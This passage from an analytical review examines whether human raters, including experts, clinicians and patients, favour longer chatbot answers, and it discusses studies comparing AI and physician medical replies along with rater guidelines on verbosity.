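MultiPref comes closest to the right design. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair, so researchers can compare how often each group chose the longer answer. According to *ResponseRank*, 227 people supplied all the judgments, which is about 184 each. About 26% of the judgments were ties in a version of the dataset without the longest texts. If ties are equally common in both groups, each group has about 15,000 votes for one answer or the other. In principle, that is enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. But with so few people, a handful of raters with strong tastes could produce such a difference by chance.

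Merging the judgments of experts and crowdworkers hides differences between the two groups. *ResponseRank* trained its models on one of the four judgments, chosen at random, and tested them against the majority. Zhang and colleagues also looked at all four raters together when they found that verbosity was a common cause of disagreement in MultiPref. That disagreement may arise because experts and crowdworkers want answers of different lengths, or because two experts disagree with each other.

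Analyzing experts and crowdworkers separately would still show only a difference between the groups on natural pairs, where longer answers often contain more information. It's also unclear what expertise means for some questions, such as whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift.

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared three doctors with different amounts of experience. The researchers took 70 real questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information center at Hannover Medical School in Germany, nearly all about a particular patient. The center's physicians had answered them in a median of 77 words. ChatGPT 3.5, given the same questions in German, used a median of 186. The three doctors saw both answers without labels:

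| Doctor's experience | Preferred the physicians' answer | Found false information in the physicians' answer | Found false information in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69 of 70 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 years | 68 of 70 | 5 | 23 |
| 23 years | 70 of 70 | 12 | 39 |

All three doctors preferred the physicians' answers almost every time, even though ChatGPT's were longer. Some of ChatGPT's errors were glaring, such as calling the insulin Actrapid a painkiller. The most experienced doctor found the most errors, but the least experienced one found more in ChatGPT's answers than the doctor with four years of experience did. With one doctor at each level, we can't separate the effect of experience from individual habits. Their preferences were also too similar to show whether experience affected them.

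Errors can't be the only reason for this preference. The doctor with four years' experience found false information in only 23 of ChatGPT's answers, so in at least 45 cases this doctor preferred the physicians' answer despite finding no false information in ChatGPT's. The physicians' answers may have suited the patients better. The instructions also told the doctors to mark down irrelevant or redundant information when scoring quality, which probably favored short answers.

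Another possible reason is that the doctors recognized ChatGPT's answers, identifying at least 69 of the 70. They also co-wrote the study, and Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that a dislike of AI advice may have influenced them. If length helped the doctors recognize ChatGPT's answers, it may have counted against those answers.

The study also shows that agreement on which answer is better is little evidence of why raters prefer it. The doctors' agreement score, where the maximum is 1, was 0.94 for which answer was better but only 0.49 for whether an answer contained false information.

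The study is good evidence that doctors will reject a long answer in favor of a much shorter one when a specialist has spent at least 30 minutes on the shorter one. A more accurate chatbot would be a harder test. The study can't show that doctors resist length better than crowdworkers would, because no laypeople took part.

### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgments of trained writers and general readers, though on literary passages rather than answers to questions. The participants were 28 writers, most of them from leading American creative writing programs, and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. The writers and several chatbots each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Both groups of participants then chose the better-written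 passage from pairs with one human and one AI text, without knowing which was which.

In one version of the test, the chatbots worked from instructions and sample passages. In the other, the researchers had also fine-tuned a chatbot on an author's complete works, which means training it further on those texts. The paper reports its results mainly as odds ratios, which correspond to these shares of choices:

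| AI text | Trained writers who chose it | General readers who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and samples | 27% | 57% |
| After fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |

General readers favored the AI text both before and after fine-tuning, while trained writers rejected it before and favored it after. Before fine-tuning, trained writers were less likely to choose a passage if an AI detector scored it as machine-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers did not penalize such passages. Fine-tuning removed most of the clichés and other signs of AI writing, and the trained writers' objections also largely disappeared.

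So training in writing seems to make people less swayed by one kind of polish, the smooth but predictable prose of an ordinary chatbot. The fine-tuned text may have fooled them, or it may have been better written, and there is no objective measure of literary quality to check their judgments against.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyzed the reasons given by the 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often called a passage easier to follow. The trained writers discussed narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, imagery and sentence structure. This suggests that ease of reading matters more to lay judges than to trained writers, as the fluency account would predict for people who have little else to judge by. But creative writing programs also teach people to explain their opinions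 of a text, so a lay judge could dislike a cliché but lack the vocabulary to say why.

The same paper reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases, but the table implies 73%. The higher figure is probably based on the majority choice among the three experts who judged each pair. If each expert independently chose the human text 73% or 74% of the time, the majority would choose it about 82% or 83% of the time.

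The trained writers earned $75 for every ten comparisons of writing quality, and the general readers earned about $15 an hour. Ten pairs contain up to 9,000 words, which take about 38 minutes to read. If a batch took an hour, including the written explanations, the trained writers earned five times as much as the general readers. They also agreed with each other far more. On the first version of the test, their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

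Careless reading could explain some of the low agreement, but not the whole difference between the groups. Random choices would have pulled the general readers toward 50%, yet they favored the fine-tuned text more strongly than the trained writers did. Pay also can't explain why the same trained writers rejected one kind of AI text and preferred the other. The choice of experts is a separate problem, because they had also written the human passages. They never judged their own, but they may have shared their colleagues' taste.

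*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes that earlier research on AI stories had conflicting results. Some studies found that average readers often preferred AI texts, while others found that literary experts preferred human ones. The human authors in the studies with literary experts were professionals, but one of the studies with average readers used average writers, so AI faced weaker competition there. The human writers' skill can't fully explain the conflict, because in another study average readers preferred AI texts even to those of top writers such as Shakespeare.

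*The Reader is the Metric* grouped readers by the features they rewarded rather than by their credentials. One group valued readability, varied vocabulary and complex sentences, and most, but not all, of its members were lay readers.

### Why experts may want longer answers

Knowledge can make a rater more demanding. A food scientist knows that a week is only safe for eggs that were refrigerated promptly, so an answer of "About a week" that satisfies a crowdworker may seem incomplete to the scientist. The scientist would have a good reason to choose the fuller answer, but could also start to associate length with completeness.

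In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) found signs that experts want complete answers. They hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to compare pairs of answers to Reddit questions. Each pair had either one human answer and one GPT-3 answer or two human answers. The experts chose the longer answer in 68% of 129 pairs, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

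The WebGPT comparisons, judged mostly by non-experts, showed a weaker preference for length than the expert judgments did. Xu and colleagues found that raters chose the longer answer 52% of the time when one answer was human and 57% when a model had written both. These figures measure the raters' choices directly, whereas *A Long Way to Go* examined the same dataset only through a reward model's scores. But the two groups judged different questions and answers, so the gap doesn't show that experts are more biased.

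Xu and colleagues also read 50 written explanations from each group, all about pairs with one human and one AI answer. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 explanations, and the WebGPT raters in 20 of theirs. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and six of the WebGPT raters'. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The WebGPT raters were much more likely than the experts to base their choice on conciseness, which suggests that experts are not the only raters who can resist a long answer.

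These counts may exaggerate the differences, because the experts had to write a paragraph, while the WebGPT raters could skip the explanation. The experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy or anything else.

One expert's choice shows how completeness can mislead. On the question of why people go bald on top but keep hair at the sides, the expert preferred an answer that gave both a hormonal cause and an environmental one, sun exposure, over an answer that offered a single theory. But the expert also wrote that baldness is due to genes, which neither answer mentioned. That explanation gives little reason to think the extra cause was important.

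Doctors often give detail as a reason too. MedArena is a site like Chatbot Arena on which clinicians ask their own medical questions. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, most of them physicians. The clinicians explained 153 of these votes. About a third of the explanations concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Detail had its largest share in documentation, at 75% of the reasons. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned clear presentation. Clinicians chose whether to explain a vote, so the reasons for the other 90% may have been different.

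### Whether length counts for less with experts

Researchers seem to give length less weight than ordinary visitors to voting sites do. SciArena is a site where researchers compare chatbot answers to questions about scientific literature. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, started with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. By January 2026, the site had 20,832 votes. Zhao and colleagues compared the effects of length and citations with those on Search Arena, a public site for chatbots that search the web. The coefficients are positive for features that voters tended to favor:

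| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the answer | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | –0.154 |

At these rates, if the chatbots were equally strong, an answer one unit longer would win about 58% of the time on Search Arena, 56% on Chatbot Arena and 54% on SciArena. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena has less length bias.

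The sites also differ in the answers they show raters. SciArena's two chatbots work from the same retrieved papers, and another model then removes bold type, bullet points and other formatting. If the answers are also closer in length, one unit on SciArena represents a smaller difference than on the other sites, and its coefficient would be lower even if experts and crowdworkers judged in the same way. To rule this out, crowdworkers would have to judge SciArena's answers.

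The results for citations are stronger evidence that expertise helps. Many citations, like a long answer, can suggest hard work. Search Arena's visitors rewarded relevant and irrelevant citations about equally, while SciArena's researchers rewarded relevant citations and penalized irrelevant ones. A difference in measurement scale could make the coefficient for irrelevant citations smaller, but not negative. However, the voters and answers differed between the two platforms, and on SciArena a language model decided which citations were relevant.

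SciArena's researchers were also consistent. They agreed with a second expert on 82% of pairs and repeated their own choice 94% of the time after at least two weeks. This suggests careful judgment, though someone with a firm preference for long answers would be consistent too. Zhao and colleagues examined a sample of 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, the top-ranked model, and concluded that its strengths included more detail about the cited papers and broader coverage, so detail still mattered to these voters even if length mattered less.

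The MedArena data don't settle whether length affects how clinicians judge quality, though Wu and colleagues conclude that it has no meaningful effect. The preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters and the rejected ones 3,804. In a model that also included formatting, citations and each chatbot's strength, the coefficient for length was 0.118 and not statistically significant. But with only 1,571 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from –0.07 to 0.32, so the true effect could be zero or as large as on Chatbot Arena.

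Bold type had a much larger coefficient, 0.631, so an answer with one unit more of it had about a 65% chance of winning. Lists had a negative coefficient, –0.399, though both estimates may be inaccurate because bold type and lists often occur together. Still, these results don't suggest that medical training makes people indifferent to presentation.

### Experts outside their specialty

The best argument that experts are less swayed by length is that their knowledge gives them a better way to judge an answer. Professional translators, for example, ranked human translations above machine ones where crowdworkers did not. If so, experts should be more easily swayed when they judge unfamiliar subjects.

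Three members of Zhao's team reviewed 150 votes from SciArena's public users. In 17 cases, the reviewer didn't know enough about the subject to judge. They considered 12 of the other 133 votes wrong. The reviewers could set aside a pair they couldn't judge, but a rater who has to choose may fall back on length or confident wording.

Clinicians on MedArena face a related problem because they ask their own questions. A neurologist may ask about an infection, and even within neurology is likely to ask about something they are unsure of. A medical license is therefore weak evidence that a clinician can check a particular answer. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that incorrect but persuasive answers may win too often. Clinicians have also rated chatbots' long answers to patients above physicians' short ones, although most of these raters knew far more medicine than the patients did.

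### How much time experts take

The experts in Xu and colleagues' study reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. They earned $3.25 per question, or $6.50 to $13 an hour, so high pay doesn't explain their attention to accuracy, but the time they spent might. A crowdworker with half an hour and a search engine could also find many errors, and the study can't show how much the experts' degrees helped.

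MedArena's clinicians worked much faster, spending an average of two and a half minutes on a pair of answers, with a median of 55 seconds. Wu and colleagues take these times as a sign of care because, they say, visitors to the general Arena typically spend only a few seconds. But two answers of typical length on MedArena total about 8,200 characters, or nearly 1,400 words. At 240 words a minute, reading both would take almost six minutes, and a clinician could read only about 220 words in 55 seconds. Clinicians may know where to look for the dose or guideline they need, but anyone who reads so little of an answer has to rely on what stands out, such as bold type.

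## Chatbot medical answers rated above physicians' answers

Since 2023, several studies have compared chatbots' answers to patients' questions with answers from physicians or other staff. Health professionals and members of the public usually preferred the chatbot's answer, which was often two to six times as long. Length could explain much of this preference. But physicians and chatbots also differ in tone, how much they explain and how much time they have, so these studies are even harder to interpret than comparisons between two chatbots.

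### ChatGPT against physicians on Reddit

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check their credentials. A verified physician had answered each question in October 2022. That December, the researchers entered the same questions into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They removed phrases that revealed which answer came from the chatbot and put the two answers in random order.

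Five licensed health professionals, all of whom co-authored the study, rated the answers. Three of them judged each pair, for a total of 585 evaluations. They chose the better answer, then scored each one from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for its empathy or bedside manner.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
| Middle half of lengths | 17–62 words | 168–245 words |
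| Chosen as better | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Average quality | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Average empathy | 2.15 | 3.65 |

The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's share of the votes is 75.0% to 81.8%, which is about the range 585 independent votes would give. But the same five people cast all the votes, so a different group of raters might give a result outside that range.

The raters' choices didn't always follow their scores. One user had run into a metal bar and had a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's much longer answer, although they gave the physician a higher average score for quality (4.67 against 4.33). ChatGPT scored much higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33). Another user asked about a cough that had lasted three to four weeks. ChatGPT scored higher for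 both quality and empathy, but two of the three raters preferred the physician, who suggested the cause might be mild asthma. ChatGPT mostly gave general advice, such as drinking fluids and using a humidifier.

Ayers and colleagues also found that physicians' longer answers did better against ChatGPT's. Raters chose ChatGPT in 71.4% of evaluations when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. These figures imply that ChatGPT won about 86% of the time against the shorter half of physicians' answers and 81% against the quarter just above the median.

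Physicians' longer answers clearly did better, but even these were generally much shorter than ChatGPT's. The longest quarter of physicians' answers started at 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168. The physicians who wrote more may also have given more useful information or taken more care.

### Criticisms of the Reddit study

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, the computer scientist Mirella Lapata said that without a control for length, we can't know whether the raters judged style rather than content. James Davenport, another computer scientist, thought the length and style of ChatGPT's answers must have made their source obvious. He also noted that ChatGPT's lead shrank as physicians wrote more, so its answers might not be rated higher than physicians' answers of equal length.

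Davenport also argued that the raters had overlooked a flaw in one of ChatGPT's answers. A user had swallowed a toothpick, and the physician said it had probably reached the intestines. ChatGPT said that if the user had no symptoms, it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. Davenport considered the physician's answer more accurate, but all three raters preferred ChatGPT's. They may have missed the problem or thought it minor. The study had no separate rating for accuracy.

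Other critics questioned whether the physicians had tried to write answers that would score well. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) pointed out that the physicians wrote in the style of a social network, while ChatGPT used its standard tone. They suggested that telling ChatGPT to respond like a Reddit user might have made the comparison fairer. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected that physicians might write differently in actual care, and that patients should judge empathy too.

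Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023) replied to the letter in the same journal. The original paper had already conceded several of the critics' points, including that raters could have mistaken length for empathy and that Reddit exchanges may not resemble ordinary medical messages. It also defended using Reddit on the grounds that ChatGPT did not meet US privacy rules for handling hospital messages, and that removing personal details from those messages might have changed the questions. These are good reasons for using a public forum, but they don't address the objection about length.

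### When almost every chatbot answer is longer

*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI and clinician replies to 59 messages from patients' electronic health records. Thirty volunteers from a Stanford research registry rated their satisfaction with the replies from 1 to 5, with three people judging each reply. Satisfaction averaged 3.96 for AI replies and 3.05 for clinicians' replies. The AI had an advantage because the researchers had tested two systems, with and without special instructions, and used the version that clinicians scored highest. They did not select among clinicians' replies in this way.

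Clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, with a standard deviation of 199, and AI replies averaged 1,471, with a standard deviation of 392. To see how far apart the groups are, we can divide the difference by a pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of both:

$$\frac{1471 - 254}{\sqrt{(199^2 + 392^2)/2}} = \frac{1217}{311} \approx 3.9$$

If both sets of lengths followed bell curves, only about 2% of clinicians' replies would be longer than 664 characters and only about 2% of AI replies would be shorter than that, which is one or two replies in each group. Clinicians' lengths can't follow a bell curve exactly, because too many would then be below zero, so a few more of their replies may be over 664 characters, but the two groups still hardly overlap in length.

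Almost no clinician in this study wrote as much as the AI. A researcher who controlled for length in a regression, as LMSYS did for the Arena votes, would therefore have to estimate the effect of length among short replies and assume that it continues among replies five times as long.

Kim and colleagues didn't attempt this correction. They measured the link between length and satisfaction separately for each group, and their results show how much the correction would depend on assumptions. Among clinicians' replies, one standard deviation of extra length went with 0.23 standard deviations more satisfaction. Suppose that a standard deviation of satisfaction is one point. An extra 199 characters is then worth 0.23 points, and length has to explain a gap of 0.91 points:

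| If the benefit of extra length | Length explains | AI's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at 600 characters | 0.40 points | 0.51 |
| Stops at 1,000 characters | 0.86 points | 0.05 |
| Continues to 1,471 characters | 1.41 points | –0.50 |

Length could explain less than half of the AI's lead, nearly all of it or more than all of it. To choose between the first two rows, we would need to know how people respond to replies of 600 to 1,000 characters, but only about ten of the study's 136 replies are likely to be in that range, most of them probably from the AI. A regression would still produce a single answer, but it would depend on the shape of the curve the researcher assumed.

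The estimate would also be imprecise, even if the effect of length were a perfectly straight line. For two groups of equal size that are 3.9 standard deviations apart, the correlation between length and authorship is:

$$r = \frac{3.9}{\sqrt{3.9^2 + 4}} \approx 0.89$$

Squaring this gives 0.79, so who wrote a reply accounts for 79% of the variation in length. A study would then need 1/(1 – 0.79), or nearly five times as many ratings, to measure the AI's lead as precisely as it could if both groups wrote replies of similar length. More ratings would fix the imprecision, but they wouldn't show how people would respond to a 1,471-character reply from a clinician. Testing that would require clinicians to write long replies or the AI to write short ones.

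### How length relates to ratings within each group

Among AI replies, the link between length and satisfaction was 0.10, which was weaker than among clinicians' replies and not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that extremely short replies may lower satisfaction. If so, an extra sentence would raise satisfaction with a two-sentence reply but make little difference to one that already has several paragraphs.

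The results fit this explanation, especially when we compare the effects over the same number of characters. AI replies varied more in length, so their 0.10 corresponds to a difference of 392 characters, and the clinicians' 0.23 to only 199. An extra 100 characters was associated with an increase in satisfaction of about 0.12 standard deviations for clinicians' replies and 0.03 for AI replies. But clinicians who wrote more may also have answered more of the patient's question, so the 0.23 can't be attributed to length bias alone.

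Length may be why the AI's replies were popular despite their coefficient of 0.10, because that coefficient only describes differences among replies that were nearly all long. If patients are satisfied once a reply reaches 800 characters, length won't matter much among AI replies but could still explain most of the AI's lead over clinicians. With only 213 ratings, the true coefficient could also plausibly be as high as 0.24.

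Satisfaction didn't consistently rise with length across the study's three specialties either. In internal medicine, length had almost no link with satisfaction (0.006), even though clinicians' replies were the shortest there, averaging 146 characters, and an extra sentence should have helped most. Endocrinologists wrote more than twice as much, at 362 characters, and got slightly lower satisfaction, at 2.90 compared with 2.94. These groups are small, with 78 and 42 ratings, but the results give some reason to doubt that clinicians could please patients just by writing more.

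*Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in replies to 19 complaints at a Singapore hospital. Patient relations staff, not clinicians, wrote the human replies, which averaged 76 words, while GPT-4's averaged 238. The 188 participants, most of them health care workers, preferred GPT-4's reply to every complaint, by majorities of 79% to 97%. Longer replies got higher scores when staff had written them, but not when GPT-4 had.

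In the same study, the estimated effect of length depends heavily on the analysis. When Yong and colleagues combined all the replies, each extra word was associated with 0.017 more points for quality on a 10-point scale. At that rate, GPT-4's 162 extra words would account for about 2.8 points, nearly the whole difference between the median scores of 8 and 5. When the researchers also adjusted for who wrote the reply, length accounted for only 0.77 points. The first estimate includes the effects of everything else that distinguished GPT-4's replies, including their politeness. The adjustment is meant to separate these effects, but very few human replies were as long as GPT-4's.

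One staff reply had 195 words. The researchers compared it with six GPT-4 replies of 181 to 212 words, and GPT-4's still scored higher. This is some evidence that length wasn't the only reason for GPT-4's success. However, it depends on a single human reply to a complaint alleging medical negligence, which may be unusually hard to answer well.

### Chatbots told to keep their answers short

The most useful test limits the chatbot's length before anyone rates its answers. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, came close to doing this. They took 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs and told three chatbots to stay within 125 words, the average length of the physicians' answers. Six cancer and palliative care specialists then scored the answers without knowing who had written them:

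| | Average words | Quality | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.56 | 3.62 |

The chatbots still scored higher for quality and empathy. GPT-4 scored almost as high as Claude for quality with 58 fewer words, so Claude's extra length can't have affected that score much.

GPT-3.5 led physicians by 0.25 points in quality and 0.74 in empathy, compared with 0.87 and 1.50 in the study by Ayers and colleagues, which used questions from the same forum. Smaller leads would be expected if length had explained part of the earlier result, although the questions, raters and physicians' answers also differed.

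Chen and colleagues matched the lengths of the answers only on average, not question by question. Judging by the confidence intervals, the length of physicians' answers varied more than ten times as much as that of GPT-4's. GPT-4 wrote close to 140 words almost every time, while some physicians wrote far more and others far less. A few very long answers probably raised the physicians' average, in which case GPT-4's answer was longer than the physician's for most questions. A better test would give the chatbot a separate word limit for each question.

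Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) did match lengths in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asking ChatGPT to answer ten patient questions, each in about as many words as a clinician had used. The 392 participants could earn up to $3 for identifying which answers came from the chatbot, and were right about 65% of the time. In the German pharmacotherapy study, which didn't match lengths, doctors identified the source almost every time. Matching lengths may make the source harder to guess, though doctors may also be better than the public at recognizing a colleague's writing. Nov and colleagues didn't ask participants which answers they preferred, so their experiment didn't directly test whether the chatbot keeps its advantage at equal length.

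*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared six senior diabetes clinicians in the UK with a system that used GPT-5.1 and could look up medical guidelines. Both answered 144 questions about glucose readings. The same clinicians then rated the answers without knowing their source, with three rating each one. They gave the AI's answers an average of 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' answers 3.58. The AI's lead was largest in empathy (1.06 points) and in how easily patients could act on the advice (0.99 points).

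The AI's answers were longer, but Guo and colleagues adjusted for word count and report that it did not explain the AI's lead. This makes length a less likely explanation if many clinicians' answers were about as long as the AI's. If few were, the adjustment has the same weakness as one based on Kim's data. Either way, the study weakens the argument that AI wins only against volunteers answering casually on Reddit, because these clinicians wrote their answers for the experiment.

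### Empathy, haste and source labels

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, repeated the study by Ayers and colleagues with members of the public, using 65 of the original questions. Each of the 1,454 participants imagined being the patient and read one answer, from either ChatGPT or the physician. A label on the answer identified its author, sometimes falsely.

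| Actual author | Label | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

Averaged across the labels, ChatGPT's answers scored about one point higher than physicians' answers for empathy and 0.9 points higher for quality. Labeling an answer as a physician's raised its empathy score by only 0.3 points and its quality score by 0.2, so labels can't explain ChatGPT's higher scores. If the raters in the original study guessed which answers came from a chatbot, as Davenport suspected, that probably lowered ChatGPT's scores, unless the raters were unusually enthusiastic about AI.

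The label results are less certain than the size of the study suggests. Ruben and colleagues excluded about 41% of the people they recruited, including those who couldn't identify the answer's supposed author. The two groups with a chatbot label ended up about half as large as the others. If people who doubted the label were more likely to fail this check, excluding them could have changed the estimate.

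Each participant read only one answer, so ChatGPT's advantage can't have come from participants seeing a long answer next to a short one. They could still have judged an answer by its length, because a 17-word reply looks short even on its own.

Eleven trained students, who didn't know that any answers came from a chatbot, also coded each answer for signs of empathy and other features. The largest difference was in how hurried the answers seemed, where physicians scored 2.42 and ChatGPT scored 1.11 on a scale from 1 to 3. ChatGPT's answers also showed more signs of listening to the patient (2.41 against 1.56), encouraged follow-up more often (2.71 against 1.61) and contained more reassurance (1.75 against 1.46). Physicians and ChatGPT used equal amounts of medical jargon.

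These features are plausible reasons for preferring ChatGPT, but length may also have contributed. Reassuring someone, explaining the next steps and referring to what they said all take words. The coders may also have thought an answer seemed hurried because it was short. Comparing long and short answers with similar amounts of reassurance would have made the analysis more convincing. Still, the limited-length answers in the cancer study also scored well for empathy, so empathy probably depends on what a chatbot writes as well as how much.

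The physicians may have been in a hurry, since they were unpaid volunteers answering strangers. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors also rated physicians' Reddit replies significantly more negatively than those of two newer chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, on every quality except the use of references. But short answers are not limited to Reddit. The clinicians in Kim's study were replying to patients in a health system, and they wrote only about 254 characters on average. Clinicians with a full inbox may not have time to write more.

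### Patients who thought the chatbot wrote too much

Only one of these studies asked patients directly about length. Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery in Germany. Two specialists and GPT-4o answered them, and another specialist corrected any errors before patients saw the answers. Across three levels of difficulty, the physicians' answers averaged 262 characters and GPT-4o's averaged 607. Then 189 patients rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

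| | Physicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Length (1 = far too short, 3 = ideal, 5 = far too long) | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Empathy | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Patients thought the physicians wrote somewhat too little and GPT-4o somewhat too much. If the length ratings rise steadily between the two average lengths, the ideal length would be around 450 characters. Yet 64.9% preferred GPT-4o's answers and 18.5% preferred the physicians', while the rest rated them equally.

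This is good evidence that these patients didn't simply think longer was better. They may have accepted some excess length because GPT-4o's answers were more complete, its largest advantage. But a long answer can seem complete before a patient has checked what it covers, so the completeness rating could also reflect length.

Completeness also plausibly explains some of the choices in the Reddit study. After a user got bleach in an eye, the physician replied in about 30 words, including advice to flush the eye and a number for poison control. ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye, said to continue for at least 15 minutes and listed symptoms that needed urgent care. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, which included details that someone with bleach in their eye could use.

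Vedder's physicians, who weren't answering on Reddit, timed themselves and spent 219 minutes on all 200 questions, or about a minute each. More time might have let them add the details that patients found missing, since the specialists in the pharmacotherapy study took far longer and did better than ChatGPT.

### Where patients preferred physicians

Patients don't always rate chatbots higher. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, compared GPT-4 with 17 Chinese oncologists using 4,257 real written consultations. They divided these into patient education, such as explaining a test result, and medical decisions, such as choosing a treatment. Three other oncologists and 20 cancer patients judged the answers. The two panels disagreed sharply about empathy, as these averages from the published counts show:

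| Type of question | Judges | Physicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient education | Oncologists | 2.48 | 4.01 |
| Patient education | Patients | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Medical decisions | Oncologists | 3.13 | 3.43 |
| Medical decisions | Patients | 3.94 | 2.56 |

On medical decisions, patients considered 93% of the physicians' answers at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of GPT-4's. They also found the physicians' answers more complete. The oncologists judged 98.0% of the physicians' answers and 96.9% of GPT-4's fully accurate, a difference too small to explain the gap in trust. Patients may have wanted a clear recommendation, or noticed that the physicians addressed their circumstances more closely.

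Ruben and colleagues cite a much smaller rheumatology study in which 17 patients rated chatbot and physician answers about equally, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower. In the cancer study, by contrast, professionals rated the chatbot higher than patients did, at least on empathy. The cancer panels read the same answers, so length alone can't explain their disagreement. When only health professionals rate the answers, as in the original Reddit study, their opinion of a chatbot's bedside manner may be quite different from that of a patient deciding on treatment.

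## Instructions and separate ratings that keep length apart from helpfulness

A developer who doesn't want raters to reward length can tell them how to treat it or ask them to score it separately from helpfulness. Nvidia has tried both in its HelpSteer datasets, which are public collections of human ratings for training chatbots.

### What raters are told about length

For one of these datasets, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people compare each pair of answers using a fixed order of priorities. Raters had to consider first whether an answer followed the instructions in the question, then whether it was correct, then its formatting, and last its clarity. Under clarity, they were to penalize "unnecessary verbosity" and irrelevant extra information. They couldn't call a tie, and if two answers seemed otherwise equal, they were to prefer the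 shorter one.

Under these rules, the short egg answer should beat the padded one, since both are correct and only one contains filler. The wrong answer should lose to both, provided the rater follows another rule and searches the internet when unsure of a fact. The fuller answer is harder to rank. Under the guidelines, incomplete answers count as less correct than complete ones, so a rater who thinks a good answer should mention prompt refrigeration would choose the fuller one before considering length. But a rater who thinks the question was only about storage time could penalize the same advice as irrelevant.

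Some of the guidelines could instead reward length. The clarity rule also favors answers that are clearer because of an "explanation or introduction", which could earn the padded answer some credit for its opening. In one of the published sample judgments, the preferred answer about photosynthesis is about twice as long as its rival. Both are correct, and the model explanation lists the longer one's style, formatting and "additional facts" as strengths. In another sample, about renewable energy, the preferred answer again has more information. Raters often learn more from examples than from rules, so these two could teach them to prefer the answer with more facts.

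Nvidia's order of priorities should help with errors, because raters must always put correctness above good writing. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues had OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data. Nvidia also told its raters to prefer an answer that expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer, which works against the appeal of a confident tone.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, built on these guidelines for a larger dataset. They encouraged raters to check claims online but prohibited them from using language models. For programming questions, they asked raters to consider whether the code had enough explanatory comments, which is sensible but gives longer answers an advantage unrelated to padding.

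### Whether instructions change choices

To find out whether the rule about shorter answers works, researchers would have to compare raters who received it with raters who didn't. Nvidia gave everyone working on the same kind of question the same rules, so its datasets contain no such comparison.

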